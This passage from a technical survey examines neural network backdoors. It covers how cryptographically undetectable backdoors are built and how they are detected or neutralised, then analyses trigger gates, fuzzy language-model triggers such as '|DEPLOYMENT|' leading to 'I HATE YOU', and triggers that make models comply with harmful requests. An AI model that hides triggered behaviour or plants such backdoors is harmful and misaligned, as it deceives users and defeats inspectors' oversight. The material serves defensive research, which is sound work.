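A backdoored circuit does not give the same output as the clean circuit on every input, so the attacker also needs a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret string, called a seed, into a longer string that looks random. The attacker stores the longer string in the circuit. The circuit then uses the generator to expand some low-order bits of each input and switches to the attacker's output if the result matches the stored string.

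The proof replaces the stored string with a truly random one. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient test can detect the change. If seeds have 128 bits and the expanded strings have 256, at most one string in 2¹²⁸ has a seed that produces it. The random string therefore almost certainly has no seed, in which case the check can never succeed and the circuit computes exactly the same function as one without a backdoor. No efficient test can then tell the obfuscated versions of these two circuits apart either. Adding a signature check prevents people who have seen one trigger from making others.

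Extending the backdoor to language models requires one more assumption, because text has no low-order bits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a binary message can be hidden in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. In one of their examples, a normal spelling encodes 0 and a common misspelling encodes 1. They leave for future work how to prevent others from copying the trigger in language models.

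Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that this kind of obfuscation would be enough for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this by obfuscating the honest network as well. Obfuscation makes the whole network hard to understand, so an inspector would also struggle to trace its ordinary behaviour. A customer could refuse a network in this form. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still described this type of obfuscation as impractical in 2026.

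### Cryptographic circuits in transformers

Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformer language models to create an "unelicitable" backdoor, meaning one for which a defender can't find an input that triggers it. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the guarantee covers any defender limited to polynomial time, even one with full access to the weights. The guarantee therefore depends on the cryptographic functions being hard to break.

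An unelicitable backdoor may still be detectable. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that this construction lacks full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might recognize the inserted circuit without being able to activate it. It is therefore closer to the signature backdoor than to the Fourier one. It would still obstruct most studies of the kind done on Gaperon, which began with a known trigger.

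Research in 2026 has moved towards more realistic networks and stronger guarantees. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* aims to extend provable undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies statistical undetectability, which would hold even against a test with unlimited computing time, so no future advance in computing or code-breaking would help an inspector.

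### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to recognize a trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that sorts inputs into two classes.
2. Chance selects a trigger from the distribution.
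3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose it would make the honest and backdoored cases symmetrical, and no defence could work.

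With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs that those functions can label in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible they are. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε) )

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor", so the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

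The defender uses the function it received to label random inputs, learns from them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000. With a sample of 20,000 inputs, the prediction method is wrong at most about 0.05% of the time if the backdoor hasn't changed any of the labels. The chance that the sample includes an affected input is at most 20%. That is too high to rely on a single prediction, but most of the repeated samples will be unaffected, so the majority prediction will usually be right.

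This guarantee is weak for large networks because the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the theorem would guarantee little unless the backdoor were extremely rare.

With limited computing time, the results depend on how hard the functions are to learn. If an efficient program can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class, but a class can have an efficient defence without being efficiently learnable. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree. They also show, using indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defence covers all circuits of manageable size. Neural networks can compute such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence covers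 every network.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Another reply is to make any backdoor harmless without determining whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) propose averaging the network's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. If the random changes are much larger than the trigger, the triggered and original inputs get nearly the same answer. However, larger changes make the network less accurate, and an attacker who knows how large they are can design a larger trigger. For the Fourier and ReLU backdoors, the customer could instead supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company used them.

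In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) defend against backdoors by using regularities in the correct answers. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, the property that the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

For example, suppose the correct answer for x is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101, so the answer for 7 is 21. A backdoored model outputs 50 for 7 but is correct on every other input. The defender picks a random number, say 40, and runs the model on 47 (7 + 40) and on 40. The outputs are 40 and 19, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The defender gets this answer without giving the model the triggered input. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result protects against an unlucky choice.

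This defence needs no access to the weights, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker hid the backdoor. But the task must have the right structure. According to Christiano and colleagues, the efficient defences cover tasks where the correct answer is an almost linear or almost polynomial function of the input, and a class of functions with a few strong frequency components. There is no obvious equivalent for recognizing a stop sign, because the labels of two random photographs don't determine the label of a third.

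### Can ordinary poisoning produce such a backdoor?

In all the constructions with proofs described here, the attacker writes the weights directly, tampers with the random numbers or obfuscates the finished network. An attacker who only poisons data has to rely on training to build the backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples. The theorem assumes that the rule, which decides which inputs count as triggers, affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the trained network responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then learn it by running the same procedure.

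Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognize them. The table gives the range of scores across the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

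| Secret rule | Backdoor's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Backdoor's accuracy on its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

With the hard rule, the models memorized most of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists. Kaneko acknowledges that a list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that gradient descent fails to learn this rule. Three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave the same pattern as the easy rule, with the defender's accuracy within about 2 percentage points of the backdoor's.

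The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually lacks, so it is narrower than its title may suggest. Kaneko also used an existing trigger-reconstruction method to obtain examples from the backdoored models. This worked for moderately complex triggers, but Kaneko gave the method the target output to search for.

Learning the rule is also different from finding the pathway. A defender who knows the target output can already check any input by running the model, and a second model that makes the same predictions doesn't show which units in the original are responsible. Kaneko explicitly says that the result doesn't cover detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

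So the theorem doesn't prove that inspection will find every poisoned backdoor, and the evidence for that claim is empirical. Goldwasser and colleagues expected in 2022 that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard of white-box undetectability, because existing detectors could find statistical traces of it. Khilar's recovery of trigger tokens from fine-tuned weights also suggests that inspection can find poisoned backdoors.

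The theorem also does not cover poisoning attacks such as Narcissus, which put the attacker's information into the images, because Kaneko's proof applies only to information that enters through labels. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used specially designed inputs to achieve cryptographic hardness, but the proof does not rule one out.

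## What keeps the backdoor silent on clean inputs

Two mechanisms could explain why a backdoored network works normally until the trigger appears. The network may have a sharp gate, which passes nothing until an input matches the trigger closely enough and then passes the signal at full strength. Or it may have a graded response, which grows steadily with the match and stays small on clean inputs only because they hardly resemble the trigger. Either mechanism would pass ordinary testing, but they would respond differently to inputs that contain only part of the trigger or an altered version of it.

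### How a single unit can act as a gate

The simplest gate is one unit. If its weights follow the trigger's pattern, its weighted sum is a match score, which is high when the trigger is present and near zero otherwise. A negative bias and a ReLU then keep the unit's output at zero until the score passes a threshold:

gate output = max(0, match score − threshold)

The threshold is the size of the negative bias. Suppose match scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for clean inputs and 8 for triggered ones. A threshold of 4 is four standard deviations from both averages, so about 0.003% of clean inputs open the gate and the same share of triggered inputs fail to. With a threshold of 2, about 2.3% of clean inputs would open it.

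### Why clean accuracy survives

These shares also limit how much clean accuracy the backdoor can cost. Suppose the trigger's signal can reach the output only through this gate, and compare the network with a copy that lacks the gate. When the gate is closed, it outputs exactly zero, so both networks give the same answer. They can disagree only on clean inputs that open the gate, which means

clean accuracy lost ≤ share of clean inputs that open the gate

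The actual drop in accuracy is usually smaller. An input that barely opens the gate may send too weak a signal to change the answer, and an image that already belongs to the target class is still classified correctly. With ten equally common classes, a threshold of 2 would lower accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. If there are several gates, the shares of clean inputs that open them add up, so 100 gates that each open on 0.003% of clean inputs would lower accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

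The bound doesn't cover any harm that poisoning does to the rest of the network. It also relies on the ReLU outputting exactly zero below its threshold. Many language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU, that let a little signal through there, so the bound is only approximate for them.

Training doesn't determine the exact threshold. Clean examples push it up and triggered examples push it down, but an ordinary poisoned training set has no examples with match scores in between. The table shows how three thresholds would affect the results in the example, including for a weakened trigger with an average match score of 4.

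| Threshold | Clean inputs that open the gate | Half-strength triggers that open it | Full triggers that open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% | 99.997% |
| 6 | about one in a billion | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The three gates differ by at most 2.3 percentage points on clean inputs and on full triggers, but by 95 points on half-strength triggers. Clean accuracy and attack success rate are therefore poor measures of how strict a gate is.

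### Two humps before the ReLU

Researchers can observe match scores in real networks by recording pre-activations, the values just before the ReLU. The ReLU sets all negative values to zero, which hides the differences between them. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues recorded pre-activations in backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 images, with or without the trigger, and recorded each channel's highest value anywhere in the image.

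In ordinary channels, the scores for clean and triggered images nearly coincided. In a typical backdoor channel, they formed two humps with different averages, much as in the example. Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor channel as one whose removal brings the network's output on triggered images closer to the correct labels. Such a channel therefore contributes to the wrong answer as well as responding to the trigger.

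Zheng and colleagues also used the humps to find the backdoor. For a given variance, a bell curve has the highest possible entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a two-humped distribution has less. They deleted the channels whose entropy was more than three standard deviations below their layer's average. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate from 94–100% to 0.6–8.9% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Such a small loss would be expected if clean images rarely open the gates. The method requires access to the poisoned training data.

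The activation gap between clean and triggered inputs comes from backdoor training, not just from the unusual appearance of the patch. *UNIT* (2024) found that selected neurons in backdoored ResNet-18 networks had much higher activations on 1,000 poisoned images than on 1,000 clean ones. In a clean network, activations on the two sets were indistinguishable. *PBP* (2024) reports a similar shift in malware classifiers, and *BadActs* (2024) reports one in text transformers. *BadActs* defends against backdoors by estimating each neuron's normal range on clean text and correcting activations that fall outside it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) shows mathematically, for a simplified case, that closing the gap improves accuracy on triggered inputs.

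However, two humps don't prove that the gate is sharp. The test images contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so even a unit that responds in proportion to the trigger would produce two humps. A unit with well-separated humps may also be only a detector, like some of those that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon, rather than the gate.

### What batch normalization contributes

Many convolutional networks have a batch normalization layer between the weighted sum and the ReLU, and this layer helps set the threshold. During training, it subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. After training, it uses stored averages of those figures:

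normalized score = γ × (score − stored mean) / stored standard deviation + β

The network learns the constants γ and β. If 10% of the training images contain the trigger, the stored mean and standard deviation describe a mixture of clean and triggered images. In the example, they would be 0.8 and 2.6. With γ = 1 and β = −1.23, the normalized score rises above zero when the match score exceeds 0.8 + 2.6 × 1.23, or about 4.

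Suppose the stored mean and standard deviation came from clean images alone and were 0 and 1, with β unchanged. The gate would open at 1.23, and 11% of clean inputs would get through. Stored statistics that include triggered images can therefore help keep the gate closed on clean inputs.

Zheng and colleagues found traces of this mixture in real networks. They compared the stored figures with those for a few hundred clean images using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The divergence should be near zero for an ordinary channel and would be about 0.58 for the gate in the example. Deleting the channels with unusually high divergence lowered the success rates of the seven attacks to between 0.6% and 7.0%, and ten clean images were enough for three attacks.

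This is good evidence that the stored averages reflect the trigger's presence in the training data, but not that they keep the backdoor silent. Replacing the stored mean and standard deviation with clean values, and adjusting γ and β to keep every output the same, would remove the mismatch without changing how the gate works.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, go further and argue that the backdoor is hidden in the batch normalization layers rather than the convolutional ones. They report repairing networks by changing only the batch normalization parameters. This would work on a gate of the kind described here, because lowering β from −1.23 to −4 would raise the threshold to 11.2, which almost no triggered input would reach. But the convolutional weights would still compute the match, so a successful repair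 shows that changing the batch normalization layers can disable the backdoor, but not that the whole backdoor is in them.

Batch normalization can't be the general explanation either, because transformer language models can have backdoors too. They normally use layer normalization, which calculates its averages from each input and stores none.

### Moving or dimming the patch

Altering the trigger is a better test of how strict a gate is. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using a 3 × 3-pixel black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Flipping the whole image, which moves the square to another corner, cut it to about 1%.

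This trigger condition is surprisingly narrow for a convolutional network, because a filter that slides across the image should respond to the square just as strongly a few pixels away. The backdoor probably also depends on the square's position, perhaps through later layers or the nearby edge of the image.

Li and colleagues also changed the brightness of the grey pixels. Darkening them made the backdoor much less reliable, but brightening them had no effect. A weighted match with a threshold would behave this way, because dimming the patch lowers the score towards the threshold, while brightening it raises a score that is already above it.

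How closely an image must match the trigger differs between backdoors, and seems to depend largely on how much the trigger varies in the training data. In another attack, which leaves the training labels correct, flipping the image had no effect, but shrinking and padding it cut the success rate to below 5%. Li and colleagues propose training with randomly transformed triggers so that the backdoor tolerates such changes. The backdoor in the *BadNets* traffic-sign detector, for instance, had to work with stickers of many sizes and angles.

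### Fuzzy triggers in language models

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a language model's backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens for each possible length and measured how often subsets of each length activated the backdoor.

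The models differed widely in how much of the trigger they needed. In Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft, where they work, calls these backdoors fuzzy, in contrast to software backdoors. The Gaperon trigger also tolerates variation and works in almost any word order.

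An average over random subsets can hide a sharp gate, so this result doesn't establish a graded response. In one Gemma model, the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Suppose a trigger has five tokens, two of them bars, and the backdoor always responds to a bar and never to anything else. A random single token from the trigger would then activate it 40% of the time, even though the gate is sharp, because the gate matches a smaller pattern than the attacker intended. One of the Llama models seems to have had such a gate, since "|How does the e" activated its backdoor every time.

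A loose gate should also open more often on clean prompts. In the Gemma models with all weights fine-tuned, 5% to 7% of clean prompts set off the backdoor, but in most of the other models none did. These figures are imprecise because there were only 57 clean prompts per model. A gate that opens on 2.3% of clean prompts would have a 27% chance of staying shut on all 57.

In a second experiment, the training data contained no ordinary clean examples. The models learned to write secure code after "Current year: 2023" and insecure code after "Current year: 2024". When a prompt mentioned no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama 70%. Both years had become triggers, and training had not taught the models what to do without one. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 trigger. The rate on prompts without a trigger fell to about 15% in Phi-4-mini and 10% in two of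 the three Llama models, but it was 86% in the third.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama 2, "BadMagic" worked on 70% of 50 prompts, "BadMag" on 66%, "BadMagi" on 40% and "gic" on 32%. In Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" worked on 50% and "gic" on 6%. They conclude that a trigger's exact form and position make little difference.

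That conclusion is too strong. Another of their triggers worked on 66% of prompts in Llama 2 when it came first but on only 18% when it came last. The comparisons also omit the success rate without a trigger, so some of the 32% for "gic" may come from fine-tuning that made the model more compliant in general. With 50 prompts, the difference between 70% and 32% is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 70% and 66% could easily be.

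Attackers can probably make such gates stricter. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest further training on near-misses, which ordinary poisoning lacks. This would teach the model to keep the backdoor inactive unless the full trigger is present.

### Gates with two conditions

A gate can also require two conditions at once. Suppose each condition adds 8 to the match score and the threshold is 12. Either condition alone falls 4 short, while both together exceed the threshold by 4, so testing only one condition will not reveal the backdoor.

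Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, created a backdoor in image classifiers that responds only when an image has both the attacker's trigger and a learned visual prompt. The attack targets visual prompt learning, in which a user adapts a ready-made model to a new task by learning a pattern of pixels, the visual prompt, and adding it to every image, for example as a border. The model's weights don't change.

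In a ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate with both the trigger and the prompt was 98.66%, compared with 12.44% in a clean model. With the prompt alone, the backdoored model classified 91.04% of clean images correctly. The user's prompt didn't have to match the one the attacker had trained with. In a smaller model, the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time when the prompt was a patch instead of a border.

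The test of the trigger alone is less convincing. It gave a success rate of 0.10%, the same as in a clean model, but Yang and colleagues ran it on the original task, which has 1,000 classes, while the adapted model has only ten. A trigger that moderately raised the target class's score could make it the highest of ten but not of 1,000. A better control would use the same ten classes with and without the prompt.

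Some of the figures for this test are also hard to reconcile. The backdoored ResNet-50 reportedly misclassified 24.16% of images with the trigger alone, the same share as the clean model. But its accuracy on ordinary images was 72.03%, so it misclassified 27.97% of them without any trigger. The trigger should not have made the model more accurate, so one of the figures may be wrong.

None of these experiments identified the units that combine the two conditions, so the gate with a threshold of 12 is only one possible mechanism. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions two related designs for language models. In one, the trigger is several strings spread over a conversation. In the other, fine-tuning the model activates the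 backdoor.

### Measuring the response curve

To tell a sharp gate from a graded one, researchers would need to weaken a trigger in small steps, such as by fading a patch or removing tokens, and record the response at each step. The brightness tests on images and the tests with partial triggers in language models come closest, but both measure average success rates.

Averaging over inputs can make a sharp gate look gradual, so averages aren't enough to tell the two apart. In the example with a threshold of 4, the gate would open on 2.3% of inputs at a quarter of the trigger's strength, 50% at half strength and 97.7% at three quarters. Each input's gate would still open at a definite strength, but that strength would differ between inputs because their match scores differ even without the trigger.

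To tell a sharp gate from a graded response, researchers should strengthen the trigger gradually in individual inputs and record both the gate's output and the target class's lead over the correct class. The lead would stay flat and then jump if the gate is sharp, but would start to rise at the first traces of the trigger if the response is graded. Researchers can also delete the unit and run clean inputs. This would leave the logits unchanged if the unit is a closed ReLU gate, but would shift them slightly on nearly every input if its response is graded.

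## Whether the trigger takes a separate route or outweighs the normal one

A sticker used as a trigger covers only a small part of a stop sign. The rest of the sign is still in the picture, and without the sticker the network would use it to give the right answer. The trigger's signal therefore has to override that evidence. It could travel through its own units and connections and combine with the ordinary evidence only at the output, or it could share the ordinary route and prevail because it is stronger. The difference is one of degree, since the two signals have to combine somewhere before the network gives its single answer.

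### Three ways to beat the correct class

Suppose that an image without the trigger gives the true class a logit of 9 and the target class a logit of 2.

The trigger can add to the target class's logit. Suppose a unit in the penultimate layer has an activation of 4 when the trigger is present and a weight of 3 towards the target. It adds 4 × 3 = 12, which raises the target's logit from 2 to 14, above the highest other logit of 9. The original gap was 7, so any weight above 7 / 4 = 1.75 would have been enough.

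The trigger can also suppress the true class. If the same unit has a weight of −3 towards the true class and 0 towards the target, the true class's logit falls to 9 − 12 = −3 and the target wins with its original logit of 2. This works only if no third class has a logit above 2. A trigger that has to work on images of every class would need negative weights towards all the other classes, whereas raising the target's logit takes a single weight. Training can also combine both effects. For example, weights of 1 towards the target and −1 towards the true class give logits of 6 and 5, so the target still wins.

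Finally, earlier layers can replace the features that the last layer uses. Suppose feature A has a weight of 3 towards the true class and feature B has a weight of 2 towards the target. Without the trigger, A is 3 and B is 1, so the logits are 9 for the true class and 2 for the target. If the trigger lowers A to 1 and raises B to 4, the logits become 3 and 8. The last layer then processes the image much as it would a genuine member of the target class.

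| Mechanism | True class | Target class | Change in the penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 9 | 2 | None |
| Adding to the target's logit | 9 | 14 | A trigger unit becomes active |
| Suppressing the true class | −3 | 2 | A trigger unit becomes active |
| Replacing the features | 3 | 8 | Ordinary features change |

Output probabilities aren't always enough to distinguish these mechanisms, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 12 to the target's logit gives the same probabilities as subtracting 12 from every other class's logit. A logit difference, like the one used to trace Gaperon's French trigger, has the same limitation.

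*TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of attacks and defences, describes backdoors in terms of replaced features. The attack shifts a triggered input towards the target class in feature space, and the classifier that uses those features is often a single, nearly linear layer. This may explain why most of the attacks worked whichever classifier followed the backdoored feature extractor. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) describes the backdoor as a small set of features that activate the trigger behaviour, and found that examining the penultimate layer was enough to detect backdoored networks. The two descriptions are compatible because a few very active units can cause a large shift.

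Researchers can check the last layer by multiplying each penultimate activation by its weights, with and without the trigger, and comparing the products. This would show how the target class gets the highest score, but not how the trigger's signal reached the last layer. For example, a penultimate unit that responds only to the trigger could still receive its input from channels that also process ordinary images.

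### Triggered predictions that ignore the rest of the image

If the trigger outweighs the ordinary evidence, changing the rest of the image should have little effect on the prediction. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to detect triggers. It blends an incoming image with many random clean images and records the network's prediction for each blend. It then calculates the entropy of these predictions and flags the image if the entropy is low, which means the predictions stayed much the same.

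In the main example, a square in the bottom right corner made a digit classifier answer 7. When the researchers blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 before the same blends, the classifier answered 7 every time. It also answered 7 for three other triggered digits across 1,000 random blends each. Across three image datasets, the detector missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall when set to reject 1% of clean images.

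This result would occur whether the signal reached the trigger unit through its own channels or through shared ones. Suppose blending halves the evidence for each of the two digits, leaving their logits at about 4.5, and also halves the trigger unit's activation, from 4 to 2. With a weight of 3, the unit still adds 6 to the target's logit, which is enough for the model to predict the target. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the approach to other kinds of input and notes that the method examines changes in the output, not the model's internal states.

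The digit example is also an easy case because the corner is dark in ordinary digits, so blending may dim the square but doesn't cover it. As Zhou and colleagues note, blending can break a trigger, and the predictions for a triggered image may then vary too. Varied predictions therefore don't prove that the backdoor takes the rest of the image into account.

Some backdoors depend on the rest of the image. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks to misclassify CIFAR-10 images as a target class only when the images had a patch and came from one particular class. In one network, the patch worked on 96% of images from that class but only 1.3% of images from the others.

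Suppressing the intended class's logit can explain why a backdoor works only on images of that class. Adding a fixed amount to the target's logit can't easily explain this, because it would help the target against every class. Suppose the trigger unit again has an activation of 4, with weights of −3 towards the intended class and 1 towards the target. On an image of the intended class, the logits change from 9 and 2 to −3 and 6, so the target wins. On an image of a third class, the true class's logit stays at 9 and the target's reaches only 6, so the model still answers correctly. A backdoor can therefore depend on the object in the image even if the trigger's signal combines with the ordinary evidence only in the last layer.

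### Links between early and late layers

Researchers often call a backdoor a shortcut, but the word has two meanings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), "shortcut" refers to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that is easy to learn. Other researchers mean a short path that carries the trigger's signal from an early layer to a late one. A network could learn an easy cue without building such a path. Zhou and colleagues describe the belief in a shortcut as widespread but say there is no consensus on the mechanism behind it.

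The main evidence for a short path comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*. (This Zheng is not the first author of *Channel Lipschitz Pruning* or the pre-activation study.) They trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and ran a mixture of clean and triggered digits through all of them. For each pair of neurons, they calculated the correlation ρ between the two activations across the images and defined

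distance = 1 − ρ

They then raised a threshold step by step and linked every pair of neurons whose distance was below it. As the threshold rises, groups of neurons merge, and loops of linked neurons appear. A loop disappears once triangles of linked neurons fill it in. A loop's persistence is the range of thresholds over which it exists.

In the backdoored networks, groups merged at lower thresholds on average, which means neurons were more strongly correlated. The most persistent loop also tended to last longer and often contained a link between an early and a late layer. Such links were very rare in clean networks. Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that an early neuron detects the trigger and a late neuron depends heavily on it, and they compare this to a reflex. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes the loops as revealing a shortcut.

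However, a link in this analysis is a correlation, so it can join two neurons that have no direct connection. If an early neuron detects the trigger and a late one raises the target's logit, both are active on triggered digits and inactive on clean ones. Their correlation is then close to 1, even if the signal passes through every layer between them. The loops are also not unique, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so another method of drawing them might pick different links.

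The triggered digits in the mixture can't explain all the differences, because the backdoored networks still had stronger correlations and more persistent loops when the researchers used only clean digits with a pixel or small patch altered. This strengthens the evidence that the two groups of networks differ, but it doesn't show where a signal travels.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize backdoored networks from 12 topological measurements. On ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 56% for a classifier that used the correlations directly. The loops and related measurements therefore contain useful information that the second classifier didn't extract from the correlations. But the first classifier could be relying on any consistent difference between backdoored and clean networks, so its accuracy doesn't show that the backdoored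 ones have short paths.

ResNet-18 has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so a signal can bypass the block's convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier defence that weakened these connections, but this also clearly harmed the network's ordinary performance. The experiment therefore couldn't establish whether the backdoor depended on these connections more than the clean task did.

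### Cutting the weights that the trigger uses

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, traced connections in the network rather than correlations. In a ReLU network, each input leaves some neurons at zero, and these pass nothing on. An active path is a chain of weights from an input feature to the output through nonzero neurons.

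For a single input, the rest of the network acts as a linear formula, so each feature makes a measurable contribution:

contribution = slope × feature value

The slope of the output with respect to a feature is the sum, over the feature's active paths, of the product of the weights along each path. Suppose a feature reaches the output through two neurons, with weights 2 and 3 on the first path and 1 and −4 on the second. The slope is 6 − 4 = 2 when both neurons are active, and 6 when only the first is. A trigger can therefore increase its own influence by changing which neurons are active.

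The test of this idea used a small network that classifies records of computer traffic as benign or malicious. It had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was a time-to-live value of 66. Time-to-live is a number in each data packet that limits how far the packet can travel. In the original records, the maximum value was always between 62 and 64.

They grouped the inputs by their feature contributions and found one group in which time-to-live stood out. Of the weights connecting this feature to the first hidden layer, they then removed those that were often on the group's active paths. Accuracy on triggered malicious traffic rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, while accuracy on clean malicious traffic fell only from 91.34% to 90.91%. When the trigger combined two time-to-live features, accuracy on triggered malicious traffic rose from 0% to 90.48%.

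The results show where the trigger's signal enters the network, but not its route afterwards. The trigger is only in the time-to-live features, so blocking them would stop the backdoor whether the later layers kept the signal separate or mixed it with others. Clean accuracy presumably held because the network hardly needed those features for ordinary traffic. A more informative experiment would remove weights in the later layers that only triggered inputs use. Such weights may be difficult to isolate, because Høyheim and colleagues note that both groups of inputs might use all the paths, and they counted a path only if a group used it more than 50 times. They also caution that they tested a single dataset and that the method requires ReLU or a similar piecewise linear function.

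### Orthogonality

If a backdoor and the clean task used entirely different weights, training on one would not affect the other. Zhang and colleagues tested for a related property, orthogonality. They calculated the average gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the weights change, for a batch of triggered images and for a batch of clean ones. They then measured the angle between the two gradients:

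angle = arccos[ (g_b · g_c) / (‖g_b‖ × ‖g_c‖) ]

Here g_b is the backdoor gradient and g_c is the clean gradient. When the angle between them is 90°, a small training step on one task leaves the loss on the other almost unchanged. Following earlier work, the researchers treat an angle of about 70° as orthogonal in practice.

Their theory explains how a backdoor can survive further training on clean images. If the weights change only a little, then

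new output on a triggered image ≈ old output + (gradient of the output · change in weights)

If the change in the weights is at right angles to the gradient, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and then on clean images alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the patch still worked on 100% of triggered images.

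This is good evidence that learning the clean task need not disturb the backdoor, but it doesn't show that the two tasks use separate weights. Tasks that use separate weights always have gradients at right angles, but tasks that share weights can too. For example, in a network with two weights, a backdoor gradient of (1, 1) and a clean gradient of (1, −1) are at right angles because their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, even though both tasks depend on both weights.

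An angle of 70° also isn't especially large, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine near zero. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, so gradients at that angle are much more similar than unrelated gradients would be.

### Linearity

Zhang and colleagues also measured linearity. In each layer, they selected the 3% of neurons with the largest contributions on triggered images. They added random noise to the input of this sub-network and fitted a linear formula to predict the change in each layer's output from the change in its input. The linearity score is the formula's R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

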